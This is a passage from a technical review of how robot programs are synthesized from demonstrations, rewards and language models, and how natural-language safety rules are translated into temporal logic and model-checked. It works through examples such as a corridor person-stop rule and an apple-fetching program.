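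The researchers tested Prolex on 40 household chores in three simulated homes, the largest with over 1,000 objects. Within two minutes, it found a program consistent with the demonstration in 80% of the 120 cases. Of those programs, 81% (about 65% of all cases) were equivalent to the one the researchers intended. But the demonstrations were unusually clean, because the researchers recorded them by writing the correct program for each chore and running it. The recordings therefore had no slips or detours, and a matching program always existed. The researchers also left out 75 of the 100 chores in one of their two sources because those chores depended on precise arm movements.

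The language model contributed less to Prolex than the other parts did. Prolex solved 8% more tasks than a version without the language model and 19% more than a version without the counting step, while a version without sketches solved none. GPT-3.5, prompted to write the whole program from the demonstration and a description of the home, also solved none, but it is several generations old, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

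Prolex generates programs in a language that makes them easier to check later. Loops in this language only iterate over finite lists of places or objects, so a program can't run forever unless one of its primitives does.

### Programs without a ready-made vocabulary or a teacher

Prolex needs someone to define "dirty", "on top of" and "grab" beforehand. *Abstraction Refinement-Guided Program Synthesis for Robot Learning from Demonstrations* presents RoboScribe, which derives its own vocabulary from raw recordings not divided into steps. It starts with a coarse description of the robot's states and keeps adding distinctions until it can find a program that solves the task. For stacking blocks, the first description might record only whether each block is in place. If no program works with that, adding a detail such as whether the gripper is holding a block might make one possible. RoboScribe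 also turns routines that recur in the recordings into loops, and its developers report that the programs extend to any number of objects.

This saves a lot of engineering but makes specifications harder to apply. The presence rule for the apple program refers to `apple_found`, and a vocabulary the system derived from positions and velocities may have no matching condition. An engineer would have to work out what each derived condition means before using it in a rule, then test that interpretation.

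Without a teacher or demonstrations, a search for programs can use a reward instead. Researchers often test such searches in Karel, a simple grid world where a program moves an agent around and picks up or puts down markers. The best earlier method in Karel, hill climbing, makes random changes to a program, runs the variants and continues from one that scores higher. Such methods need tens of millions of program runs to solve a task, and at one minute per run on a physical robot, ten million runs would take 19 years.

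Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, reduce the number of runs by starting from programs written by a language model. The model has seen little code in Karel's own language, so they have it write restricted Python first and then translate it into Karel's language. This produced more runnable programs and better scores than writing Karel code directly. Their version of hill climbing then tests more variants per step as the search goes on. They report that the method needs far fewer runs than earlier ones and also works on two new tasks when a user supplies only an English description.

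In Karel, conditions such as whether a wall is directly ahead are always evaluated correctly, but a robot that relies on a camera can get them wrong. A search like this also optimizes only what its reward measures. If the reward depends only on the number of apples delivered, a program that never stops for people can get the top score.

### Vision-language models as the source

Two systems from 2026 use vision-language models (VLMs) to supply the examples or interpret the demonstration. *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (Adami, Tubaldo et al., 2026) trains a model to produce behaviour trees without real-world recordings. The researchers generated 10,000 simulated tabletop scenes with randomly placed coloured shapes. For each scene, Gemini 3 Flash wrote an instruction, such as placing the pink prism on the green box, and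 then a behaviour tree to carry it out. The researchers used these examples to fine-tune Pixtral-12B, an open model small enough to run locally.

Every tree must follow a fixed grammar and can use only eight primitives as leaves. A parser can reject a malformed tree before the robot moves, but it would accept a well-formed tree that puts the prism on the wrong box. The researchers checked their training data for both kinds of error. A script tested the syntax and object names of all 10,000 trees and found two errors. People then read a random sample to check whether the trees did what the instructions said, and saw no systematic mistakes. The trained model's trees ran on two robot arms, with a separate system supplying object positions. None of the eight primitives detects a person, so no tree built from them could implement the person rule.

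The second system, NeSyCR, starts from a video. *Cross-Domain Demo-to-Code via Neurosymbolic Counterfactual Reasoning*, by Kim, Choi and colleagues, addresses the problem that the scene in the video rarely matches the robot's. In one case, a person puts objects away in two parallel drawers, but the robot's drawers are at right angles, and neither can open unless the other is closed. A program translated directly from the video tries to open both.

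NeSyCR first uses a VLM to turn key frames from a demonstration into lists of facts, such as which drawer is open. The VLM also proposes an action for each change, with preconditions and effects like those in a planning file. A conventional plan validator checks that each action leads from one list of facts to the next, and the VLM tries again if it does not. The VLM then describes the robot's actual scene in the same terms, and the validator steps through the demonstrated procedure from that starting point. When the validator reaches an action whose preconditions are false or whose effects don't match the demonstration, the VLM proposes a replacement or removes the step, and the validator checks the revision. Finally, the VLM translates the revised procedure into code.

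Kim and colleagues report that NeSyCR improves task success by 31.14% over Statler, their strongest baseline. This figure is in percentage points and appears to be the simple average of the gains in simulation and on a real robot. In 440 simulated scenarios, NeSyCR succeeded 73% of the time and Statler 48%, a gap of 24.77 points. On a real robot, the rates were 87.5% and 50%, a gap of 37.5 points, but the reported error margins suggest only eight trials each. The simulated result is much better evidence and amounts to a relative gain of about 51%.

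The validator accounts for much of this. In an ablation on medium-difficulty scenarios, success fell from 68% to 50% when nothing checked the revised actions, and to 34% without the checked model of the demonstration. But the validator relies on facts and preconditions that the VLM wrote. If the VLM misses that the drawers block each other, the validator will approve a procedure that opens both. The final translation into code also comes after the last check, so a translation error would go unnoticed until the robot ran the program.

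### What a high agreement rate can hide

A proof about an extracted program does not apply to the policy it was extracted from. In toy Pong, the tree failed from a starting position where the neural network did not, and Bastani and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether the network would fail from others. They have a proof only for the repaired tree. If an engineer extracts a tree to explain a network, verifies the tree and then runs the network on the robot, the robot's behavior remains unverified.

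If the robot runs the tree, it matters what the tree left out. Agreement with the teacher is a poor guide to this, as Bastani and colleagues show with a small constructed example. With numbers filled in, the robot starts in the middle of a corridor with 99 cells on either side. A side door one cell before the left end leads to a reward of 300, and the right end has a reward of 299.5. The teacher goes left and takes the door.

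A student that always goes left makes the same choice as the teacher in 99 of the 100 cells it visits, but it walks past the door and earns no reward. A student that always goes right agrees with the teacher only in the last of the 100 cells it visits, but it earns a reward of 299.5. Choosing between them by agreement with the teacher would therefore select the student that fails.

VIPER's weights solve this case because the teacher's reward estimates are lower for actions that miss the door, but they can't help with situations missing from the data. In the earlier corridor example, 1% of the states contained a person, and the tree that always drives agreed with the teacher 99% of the time. If the student's runs had included no people, the same tree would have been just as dangerous but agreed 100% of the time, and VIPER would have had no states with a person to weight.

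Making a program smaller can have a similar effect. On Atari Pong, a VIPER tree with 127 nodes scored 20 out of 21, while a perfect score took 769 nodes. Most of the larger tree evidently serves to gain the last point. An engineer who chooses the smaller tree because it is easier to read gives up the behaviour that wins that point, and on a robot the rare behaviour might be stopping for a child. Trees can't approximate some controllers well, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that the extracted policy then performs poorly.

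Demonstrations have the same weakness. Every program Prolex returned reproduced its demonstration exactly, yet 19% were not the intended program. Patton and colleagues trace these failures to demonstrations that showed too little. Prolex can learn an `if` only when the recording includes objects that meet the condition and objects that don't. If someone demonstrates the apple task in a kitchen that has an apple, a program can reproduce the recording without a branch for kitchens that have none.

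Copying a demonstration closely can also be a mistake when the scene changes. In Kim and colleagues' simulated scenarios, Demo2Code, which has no step for adapting the procedure, stayed about as close to the demonstrations as NeSyCR but succeeded only 24% of the time.

A low training loss does not guarantee that a model will generate reliable behaviour trees. Adami and colleagues trained one version of their model only on the text of the trees, and its loss fell almost to zero. It still produced less reliable trees than a version also trained on the prompts, because it had not properly learned where a tree should begin and end.

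An engineer can get a more useful number by starting test runs in the situations that matter, such as a person stepping into the corridor, and reporting agreement for those runs separately. The engineer can also check the extracted program against the safety rules, without reference to the teacher. A checker whose model includes people will find that the always-drive tree breaks the person rule, however rare people were in the training data.

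## Stating safety rules in logic and tying them to sensors

A checker can compare a program with the person rule only after someone has written that rule as a formula. Users give robots rules in English, and language models increasingly translate them into formulas. A formula can be grammatical and still require the wrong behaviour, so proving that a program satisfies it doesn't prove that the program follows the intended rule. Even a correct formula depends on sensing, because the robot uses a camera and a detector to determine whether `person_observed` is true.

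### Three readings of "stop when you see a person"

The person rule is only one reasonable translation of this sentence. Here it is with two others:

- Stop at the next step: `G(person_observed → X stop)`.
- Stop eventually: `G(person_observed → F stop)`.
- Stay stopped until the person leaves: `G(person_observed → X (stop W corridor_clear))`.

Unlike U, W ("weak until") allows the robot to wait for ever if the corridor never clears. The last formula needs the separate proposition `corridor_clear` because a person can be in the corridor but out of the camera's view.

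Suppose the camera sees a person at step 2, the person is behind an open door at steps 3 and 4, and the corridor is empty at step 5. Three robots respond differently:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `person_observed` | no | yes | no | no | no |
| `corridor_clear` | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Robot A | drives | drives | stops | drives | drives |
| Robot B | drives | drives | drives | stops | drives |
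| Robot C | drives | drives | stops | stops | drives |

Robot C satisfies all three formulas. Robot A satisfies the next-step and eventual versions but drives at step 4, while the person is still behind the door. Robot B satisfies only the eventual version. If the person had stayed in view, the next-step version would also have kept the robot stopped, because each new sighting triggers another stop.

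The eventual version is very weak, since a robot that drives past everyone all day and stops at its dock in the evening satisfies it. Yet a model can easily produce this formula because the English sentence gives no deadline. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023), which describes a system that enforces safety rules on robots, gives its language model some examples with F and others with X. Models also add deadlines that the English does not state. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o translated an aerospace requirement into a formula that wrongly required an output to change immediately when the system entered a certain mode.

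### Translating instructions and catching mistakes

These formulas belong to linear temporal logic (LTL). Lang2LTL, an early system from *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (2023), translates robot commands into LTL. It picks out the places a command mentions, replaces them with placeholders and translates the simplified sentence. "Never go to the bank" becomes "never go to A", which has the same formula in every city. Lang2LTL then uses a map to identify the place A stands for. It handled navigation commands in 21 cities without retraining, and a physical robot using it followed 52 commands in two indoor spaces. The test data contained 2,125 different formulas, all built from 47 templates.

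A model may give a different formula each time it translates the same rule. SELP, a robot planner from 2024, samples several formulas, groups the ones that are logically equivalent and keeps one from the largest group. Grouping by meaning is necessary because `G ¬A` and `¬F A` look different but forbid the same runs. This vote removes occasional errors, but it can't remove an error that the model makes most of the time.

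Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, put a limit on how often the translation may be wrong. The user chooses an acceptable error rate α, and the method aims to produce a formula equivalent to the instruction with probability at least 1 − α. It builds the formula one piece at a time:

1. Ask a language model several times for the next operator or proposition, and treat the frequency of each answer as a rough measure of confidence.
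2. Keep a set of plausible answers. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, uses instructions with known translations to decide how large this set must be to contain the correct answer at the required rate.
3. If only one answer is left, add it to the formula.
4. If several are left, put the same question to a second model and keep the answers that appear in both sets.
5. If that still leaves several, ask the user to choose. If none is correct, abandon the translation.

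The instruction "Pick up the red box and place it in storage" becomes a formula of the form `F(picked_red_box ∧ F(in_storage ∧ placed))`. Sundarsingh and colleagues report success rates as high as 99% on new instructions. In one comparison, adding the second model cut the share of formulas that needed a user's help from 36.5% to 4%.

The guarantee holds on average over instructions drawn from the same distribution as the calibration examples. If 2% of a robot's instructions are safety rules about people, the method could mistranslate all of them and still meet a 95% guarantee by doing well on the rest. An engineer who needs the guarantee to hold for safety rules has to calibrate on safety rules.

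*NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) compares candidate formulas by the runs they allow. It gets four candidates from two language models and converts each into an automaton, a small state machine that accepts exactly the runs satisfying the formula. Subtracting one automaton from another gives the runs that one candidate allows and the other forbids. If one candidate were the next-step version of the person rule and another the version that waits for a clear corridor, Robot A's run would be one of these. A language model then judges whether the English sentence permits such a run, which should be easier than writing a formula. The two models that wrote the candidates use its answers to revise them.

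If all four candidates contain the same mistake, no run reveals a difference between them, and the system accepts the mistake. Saha and colleagues tolerate this risk because their models agreed on a correct answer much more often than on a wrong one. Comparing runs also added little accuracy on the benchmarks. Ordinary prompting with the same models and number of examples scored within six percentage points of the full system on every test set and slightly beat it on one.

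LIMP, a system Quartey describes, lets the user check the translation by showing which objects the model found in the instruction and what order of steps the formula implies. Fixed rules turn the formula's automaton into English statements, so the user doesn't have to read logic or trust a second model to paraphrase it. If the user corrects something, the language model tries again.

Quartey tested LIMP without these corrections on 150 instructions in five real environments, using a 2023 version of GPT-4. On 37 instructions with complicated timing, LIMP put the subgoals in the intended order 76% of the time, and its plan satisfied every constraint 65% of the time. Code as Policies, using the same model, scored 35% and 38%. Both systems scored 100% on 25 simple instructions. These measures are looser than logical equivalence, so they aren't comparable with most other translation scores.

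### Correct syntax and correct meaning

Two formulas have the same meaning if exactly the same runs satisfy both, and software can check this automatically. Researchers can therefore score a translation against a reference formula even when the two are written differently. A translation can have correct syntax and still fail this test, as most of the formulas in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) did. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) reports a similar gap between correct syntax and correct meaning for TLA+, a language for specifying ordinary software, although most attempts there failed on syntax too.

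| Test set | What wrote the formulas | Correct syntax | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 short robot instructions | System of Saha and colleagues | not reported | 88% |
| Test set of *NeuroNL2LTL* | That paper's own system | 94% | 28% |
| Same | GPT-4o with five examples | 78% | 15% |
| 112 aerospace requirements in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* | GPT-4o without examples | not reported | 44% |
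| TLA+ specifications for ordinary software | Language models, best reported rates | 27% | 9% |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, while Saha and colleagues used models from 2026, so the table doesn't show how much of the variation comes from the models and how much from the test sets. A separate comparison isolates the difficulty of the text. The four candidates in Saha and colleagues' system had the same meaning for 87% of the short instructions, which averaged nine words, and for 25% of the sections of Virginia's driving law, which averaged 273 words.

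*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) tested models on 1,475 formulas and found that they failed more often when the formula had a larger automaton or more deeply nested temporal operators. The length of the English text had a less consistent effect. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), every model perfectly translated one software requirement with many propositions, because its English closely followed the structure of the formula. Most of the errors in that study concerned how conditions related to each other.

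Syntax errors are easier to fix than errors in meaning. A parser can detect a malformed formula so that the model can be prompted again, and *LTLCodeGen* (2025) has the model write code that produces the formula. Neither method would catch an F ("eventually") where the user meant an X ("next").

The reference formulas themselves can be wrong or debatable. Saha and colleagues found that 76% of the test examples in one widely used dataset also appeared in the training data. They also questioned the formulas for instructions such as "first go to A, then go to B and stay there". The dataset's formula allowed the robot to visit B before A, but they argue that "first" should rule this out. After they removed examples that depended on this choice and clarified a few others, their system's score rose from 88% to 96% on one dataset and from 76% to 100% on another. Many of the apparent errors were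 therefore disagreements about English, which only the person giving the instruction can settle. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports a requirement in another benchmark that made no sense even when read alongside its reference formula.

The Virginia sections had no reference formulas, so Saha and colleagues took one of the shortest runs that each translated formula forbids and asked reviewers whether the law forbids it too. For 89 of 106 sections (84%), most reviewers said it does. This test can expose a formula that forbids too much, but not one that allows too much, which is the more dangerous error in a safety rule.

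One of Saha and colleagues' examples has this problem. When an emergency vehicle approaches, the law requires drivers to pull over as quickly as conditions permit and wait for it to pass. The generated formula uses F for "as quickly as conditions permit". Read literally, it also accepts a driver who ignores the siren and pulls over an hour later, though Saha and colleagues present this use of F as a strength.

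### When the model has already read the program

A model that writes a specification after seeing the code may describe what the program does instead of what the user wanted. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured this with C programs submitted to programming contests. They gave three models a problem description and a program, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a formal specification. A verifier then checked the program against the specification.

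Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong. A faithful specification should make these programs fail verification, so a pass is a bad sign. The table shows what happened to them:

| Outcome | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, and exposes the bug | 26% | 25% | 24% |
| Program passes because the specification copies the bug | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| Program passes because the specification is too weak | 1% | 4% | 4% |
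| Program fails, but the specification is wrong | 17% | 11% | 12% |
| Researchers could not classify it reliably | 34% | 9% | 13% |
| Invalid syntax | 19% | 46% | 43% |

The researchers classified the specifications automatically by running test cases, and these labels agreed only moderately with human judgements. Some of GPT-5.5's unclassified specifications may be correct, because it tended to write complicated ones that the tests could not handle. The researchers also turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the success rates may understate what these models can do.

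Wang and colleagues had the models work out the requirement before looking at the code, but this raised the total number of faithful specifications across the three models only from 676 to 680 out of 2,709. Adding up to three rounds of repair raised the total to 799. GPT-5.5 did best after one round and then got worse, perhaps because further repairs moved its specifications towards the faulty code.

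*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,716 generated Rust programs with their specifications and proofs. Only 42% of those the verifier accepted passed three further checks: that the specification was not vacuous, gave the right answers on test cases, and was provably equivalent to a reference. In one example, a function had to return the shortest list in a collection. The specification required only that the result have the right length, not that it come from the collection, so given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9].

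The 42% probably understates quality somewhat, because a correct specification can fail the equivalence check if the prover does not find a proof. The researchers also picked out 61 suspicious references from 762 and judged 36 of them probably defective.

Both studies concern ordinary software, with loops, arrays and detailed conditions on inputs and outputs. Their percentages probably don't carry over to robot safety rules, which are often much shorter. The tendency to copy a fault might carry over, though neither study tested this on robots. The apple program never checks for people, so a model asked to write safety rules after reading it might leave people out too.

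Spacecraft software is a closer comparison because it also runs in a control loop with sensors. Ma, Liang and colleagues worked with 79 real requirements in *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (2026). They found that general-purpose models left out the next-step operator X when a change had to happen in the next control cycle, omitted conditions that the text only implied, and broke technical phrases into meaningless propositions. Their system first rewrites each requirement in a template with a mandatory slot for timing, then applies fixed rules to produce the formula. It reached 85% precision and 88% recall.

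Their system also uses a dictionary that links phrases to program variables. For example, "the sun is detected" becomes `flagSP = TRUE`. The dictionary specifies which variable the formula refers to, but it doesn't establish that the flag is true whenever the sun is in view.

### When `person_observed` counts as true

The state map takes the robot's state, including its sensor readings, and returns the propositions that are true. *Data-Efficient Learning of Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translators* (2023) defines each proposition p by a function g of the state x, with p true exactly when g(x) ≤ 0. If "near the person" means within two metres, g(x) would be the distance to the person in metres minus two. For `person_observed`, g(x) might be a threshold minus the detector's score, so with a threshold of 0.5 the proposition is true when the score is at least 0.5.

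The threshold turns an uncertain score into a definite yes or no, but Quartey warns that the uncertainty remains. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance that a person is there only if someone has checked the scores against real outcomes. In LIMP, an engineer can set the distance that counts as "near" or let the language model infer it from the instruction. If the model infers it, the model may be choosing part of the state map as well as the formula.

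A rule can only use propositions that the state map provides. Saha and colleagues name missing propositions as the main limitation of their driving-law study, even though they had a model generate 352 propositions. The law on aggressive driving lists several offences, such as speeding and following too closely, but the generated formula was just `G ¬ego_aggressive_driving`, where "ego" is the car itself. The formula is correct but omits these offences, so the state map has to define aggressive driving.

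The map can also be wrong about the world. If `person_present` is true when a person really is in the robot's path, the user wants `G(person_present → X stop)`, but a proof about the program establishes `G(person_observed → X stop)`. Closing the gap requires another premise, `G(person_present → person_observed)`, which means that the detector never misses anyone. When the detector misses someone, `person_observed` is false, so the implication is true whether or not the robot stops. The robot can then drive into the person without breaking the verified rule. In LIMP, misclassified objects were the main source of error in locating things. Users could see these mistakes in a 3D view but had no interactive way to correct them.

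### Five missed frames in a row

Suppose a camera takes ten frames a second and the detector misses a person in 10% of frames. When someone steps into the corridor, the robot can brake in time if it detects them in at least one of the first five frames, or within half a second.

If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all five frames is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. A robot with 1,000 such encounters a year would fail to brake about once a century.

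But consecutive frames look almost the same, so misses tend to come together. If someone in a dark coat is hard to see in one frame, they'll probably be hard to see in the next. Suppose one encounter in ten is like this, and the detector misses 91% of frames in these encounters and 1% in all the others. The overall miss rate is still 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 10%. The chance of missing all five frames is now:

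0.1 × 0.91⁵ + 0.9 × 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.062

This is about one encounter in 16, or 62 failures a year. Giving the robot ten frames instead of five would reduce the chance of failure to one in ten billion if misses were independent, but only to 3.9% here. The miss rate per frame is the same whether or not misses are independent, so an engineer who measures only that rate can't tell which case applies. It is more useful to measure how often the detector misses a person for an entire encounter.

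Independent misses cause more trouble than correlated ones when the robot is already waiting. Suppose the state map sets `corridor_clear` to true after a single frame without a detection. With independent misses, there is a 65% chance that the detector will miss the person in at least one of the ten frames in a second, and the robot may then start moving towards them. With the correlated misses, the chance is about 19%. Requiring 20 consecutive frames without a detection would make a false start much less likely without changing the formula.

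Lowering the detection threshold would also reduce misses but cause more false alarms. If 1% of empty frames triggered a stop, the robot would halt about every ten seconds in an empty corridor. The person detector still needs a threshold low enough to catch people who are hard to see. False alarms are the dangerous error for the presence rule, so the apple detector needs a threshold high enough to reject tomatoes.

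## Model checking a generated program

To check a program against a formula, a model checker needs a finite model of everything the program can do and everything the sensors can report to it. Yang and colleagues describe how to build this model automatically from a Python program. The apple program is small enough to check by hand in the same way. It fails the person rule at the first step and passes after two rounds of repair. Yang and colleagues also claim that verified programs stay safe when a robot runs them one after another. This is true for the person rule under some conditions but false for the single pick-up rule.

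### From Python to states and transitions

A parser first turns the program into a syntax tree, which shows how the statements are nested. The top level of the apple program contains only the first call to `go_to` and the `if` statement. The other three action calls are inside the `if`.

An algorithm then uses fixed rules to replace each construct in the tree with a piece of an automaton, a set of states joined by transitions. A call to an action primitive becomes a state in which the robot performs that action. An `if` becomes a fork, with one transition for each result of its condition, and a `while` becomes a cycle with an exit. The algorithm links the pieces into one automaton for the whole program.

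This works only if every primitive is either a sensing function that returns true or false, or an action function that makes the robot do something. A function that returns coordinates, such as the `get_pos` call that Liang and colleagues use, is neither. The algorithm also can't convert a construct that it has no rule for.

If the conversion produces an automaton that leaves out a run the program can produce, the checker may miss a violation. Allowing a run that the program could never produce is less serious, because the worst result is a false alarm. The pseudocode in the first version of the paper, from October 2024, appears to leave out possible runs because it links each new piece of the automaton to the first state of the previous piece instead of the last. This makes no difference after a single call, but after a block of several calls, the automaton would have no run in which the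 robot finishes the block and carries on. The researchers' software may well link the pieces correctly, but this step is worth checking when reimplementing the method from the pseudocode.

Here is an automaton for the apple program:

| Program state | What the robot does | Next program state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stands still | 1 |
| 1 | Drives to the kitchen | 2 |
| 2 | Looks for an apple | 3 if it sees one, otherwise 6 |
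| 3 | Picks up the apple | 4 |
| 4 | Drives to the table | 5 |
| 5 | Puts the apple down | 6 |
| 6 | Stands still | 6 |

State 0 is the moment before the first call. State 6 repeats forever because temporal logic describes runs that never end. The proposition `stop` is true in both states, where the robot is idle. Looking for an apple has its own state because the robot needs time to look around the room. The person detector runs all the time, so the program can read it without using a step.

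### Adding the sensors

The program's next move depends on sensor readings, so the checker also needs a model of the sensors. Yang and colleagues use the most permissive model possible. It is a transition system with one state for each combination of true and false sensor propositions, and a transition from every state to every state, including itself. A person can therefore be in view at one step, gone at the next and back at the one after.

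The product automaton combines the two models. Each of its states is a pair (p, q), where p is a state of the program and q is a sensor reading. It has a transition from (p, q) to (p′, q′) when two things are true:

- The program moves from p to p′ when the reading is q.
- The sensors can change from q to q′, which in this transition system is always possible.

The propositions true in (p, q) are the robot's action in p and the sensor propositions in q. A run must start with the program in its initial state, but the first sensor reading can be anything. The program satisfies a rule in this model if every run of the product automaton satisfies it.

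The apple program needs two sensor propositions, one for a person and one for an apple, which give four possible readings. The program has seven states, so the product has 28 states, each with four possible successors.

For a safety rule, the checker only has to look for bad prefixes, which are finite beginnings of a run that already break the rule, whatever happens next. Kupferman and Lampert explain in *On the Construction of Fine Automata for Safety Properties* that the rule can be turned into an automaton that recognises its bad prefixes. For the person rule, `G(person_observed → X stop)`, this automaton needs three states. In the first, no stop is due. In the second, the robot has just observed a person, so the next step must be a stop. In the third, the robot has broken the rule. The checker runs this automaton alongside the product and searches outwards from the initial states. If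 it reaches the third state, the path it took is a counterexample. If it explores every reachable state without finding one, it has proved that the product satisfies the rule.

### The apple program fails, twice

The search through the apple program ends almost immediately:

1. The robot stands still, and a person is in view.
2. The robot drives to the kitchen.

The rule required a stop at step 2. This counterexample is the shortest of many. A person is in view in 14 of the 28 product states, and in nine of those the robot does not stop next. The other five satisfy the rule by coincidence. For example, if a person appears while the robot is putting the apple down, the robot stops next only because the program has finished.

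The obvious repair is to wait until nobody is in view before driving:

```python
def wait_for_people():
    while person_observed():
        stop()
```

Suppose an engineer calls this function before each `go_to` and runs the checker again. The first counterexample is gone, but there is a new one:

1. The robot stands still, and nobody is in view.
2. The robot drives to the kitchen, and a person is in view.
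3. The robot looks for an apple.

This version could pass in a model where the reading changes only when the program asks for it, but here five product states still lead to a violation. The engineer therefore has to add the wait before every primitive:

```python
def fetch_apple():
    wait_for_people()
    go_to("kitchen")
    wait_for_people()
    if is_in_room("apple"):
        wait_for_people()
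        pick("apple")
        wait_for_people()
        go_to("table")
        wait_for_people()
        place("apple")
```

This automaton has 12 states, the original seven plus one for each wait, so the product has 48 states. A person is in view in 24 of them, and the next action is a stop in all 24, so the program satisfies the person rule in this model.

Yang and colleagues gave their outdoor robot a rule that only forbids driving at the next step. The first repair would have been enough to satisfy that rule, provided `go_to` is the only call that makes the robot drive, because neither `go_to` comes directly after the other. The program therefore needs two waits under this rule and five under the other, though the two formulas are similar.

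The whole drive to the kitchen is still one step of the model, so the proof does not show that the robot stops for anyone on the way.

The repair also creates a new way to fail. In the original program, the robot picked up the apple straight after seeing it. Now it may wait in front of the apple while a person is there, and that person may take the apple. The presence rule doesn't catch this, because `apple_found` stays true once the robot has seen an apple. An engineer who wants to prevent this would have to write a stricter rule and make the robot look for the apple again after each wait.

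### How the model grows

With n sensor propositions there are 2ⁿ readings, so each new proposition doubles the number of product states. The length of the program matters much less, because each extra program state adds only one more copy of the readings. For the original seven-state program, the numbers are:

| Sensor propositions | Readings | Transitions between readings | Product states |
|---|---|---|---|
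| 2 | 4 | 16 | 28 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 7,168 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1.1 trillion | 7,340,032 |

A computer can manage seven million states, but not a list of a trillion transitions. Yang and colleagues cite NuSMV as their model checker. It is symbolic, so it handles large sets of states as formulas and doesn't have to list them one by one. "Any reading can follow any other" is about the simplest possible formula, so the problem is easier than the last row of the table suggests.

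An engineer can also leave out every proposition that neither the program nor the rule mentions. This can't change the result, because no reading in this model limits any other. In most models the omission would need justification, because a sensor that the program ignores could still limit what another sensor reports. Checking the apple program against the person rule takes only four readings, even if the robot has 20 detectors.

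### False alarms from impossible readings

A real robot's sensors produce only some of the sequences in this model, so a proof that covers every sequence in the model also covers the real ones. The permissive model is therefore conservative. The engineer doesn't have to predict how people move around the house, and overlooking the possibility that someone is at home can't invalidate the proof.

Some counterexamples describe things that can't happen. Suppose a robot has the propositions `in_kitchen` and `in_bedroom`. The checker will consider runs in which both are true, and may reject a good program because it misbehaves when the robot is in two rooms at once. *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*, by Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, describes the same problem for software in general. Engineers typically check a component against all possible environments, although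 it only has to work in particular ones.

A more detailed model of the environment removes such alarms. Several of the same researchers took this approach in an earlier paper on driving, *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*. They built a separate automaton for each kind of traffic scene, such as a left-turn signal or a two-way stop sign, and checked the language model's output against 15 rules. But someone has to build each automaton, and the proof doesn't cover events that the automata omit. The paper's first rule is also the weak "stop eventually" version of the person rule.

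A reasonable compromise is to start by allowing every reading and add an assumption only when a counterexample turns out to be impossible. "The robot is never in two rooms at once" is a safe assumption if one location system sets both propositions. "The apple stays where it is" would also remove some counterexamples, but it isn't safe to assume in a house where people can move the apple.

Some requirements fail in the permissive model no matter what the program does. For example, in one possible run a person is in view at every step, so the repaired apple program waits forever. This satisfies the person rule but never delivers an apple. To prove that the apple eventually reaches the table, an engineer would have to assume that people eventually leave. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by dealing only with safety rules.

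### Running verified programs in sequence

Suppose an engineer has verified ten short manoeuvres and wants the robot to perform any five in a row, with repeats allowed. There are 100,000 possible sequences. If verified programs always stayed safe when run in sequence, the original ten checks would be enough.

Yang and colleagues offer a theorem to this effect. They model a sequence of two programs as a joint automaton, which consists of both product automata and some joining transitions from states of the first program to initial states of the second. In the version of October 2024, the theorem has two conditions:

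1. Each program satisfies the safety rule on its own.
2. Take any finite history h that is not a bad prefix, and any joining transition, from state q to state q′. Adding these two steps to h does not produce a bad prefix. In symbols, h · L₁(q) · L₂(q′) ∉ BadPref, where L₁ and L₂ give the propositions true in a state and BadPref is the set of bad prefixes.

If both are true, according to the theorem, the joint automaton satisfies the rule.

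The second condition prevents failures between one program and the next. Suppose the first program ends as soon as the robot puts the apple down, with a person in view, and the second begins by driving off. Each program could be correct on its own, but the sequence breaks the person rule. This can't happen if every program begins and ends with a step in which the robot stands still.

With that precaution, the theorem holds for the person rule. A run breaks this rule only if a step with a person in view is followed by a step without a stop. Any two neighbouring steps are both in the first program, both in the second, or on either side of the join. The first condition covers two of these cases, and the second covers the remaining one.

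### Two programs that each pick once

The single pick-up rule, `G(pick → X G ¬pick)`, is a harder test. If the first program fetches an apple and the second fetches a cup in the same way, each calls `pick` at most once, so both satisfy the rule and the first condition is true.

The second condition is also true. A history that has not broken the rule contains at most one pick. The robot stands still on both sides of the join, so the two added steps contain no pick, and the total is still at most one. By the theorem, the sequence should satisfy the rule, but the robot picks twice when the kitchen has both an apple and a cup.

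The error is in the last part of the proof. Yang and colleagues split a run of the joint automaton into the part from the first program, the join, and the part from the second program. They argue that the part from the second program contains no bad prefix because that program satisfies the rule. This is correct if that part is a run on its own, but in the sequence it follows the first program's actions, so a pick in the second program breaks the rule if the first program has already made one.

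*Composing Specifications*, a paper from Digital Equipment Corporation, describes this difficulty in general terms. A component guarantees its behaviour only if its environment behaves as assumed. The cup program's environment includes what has already happened, and its proof assumed that the robot had not yet picked anything up.

The same paper by Yang and colleagues extends the theorem to any number of programs. There the second condition applies to every state q of a program, not only to the states where one program hands over to another. The apple and cup programs no longer meet it, because a history with one pick followed by the state in which the robot picks is a bad prefix. But almost no other programs meet it either. A history that ends with a pedestrian in view, followed by a state in which the robot drives, breaks the driving rule, so no program that ever drives could be part of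 a sequence. The researchers probably meant only the handover states, but then the pick-up problem returns.

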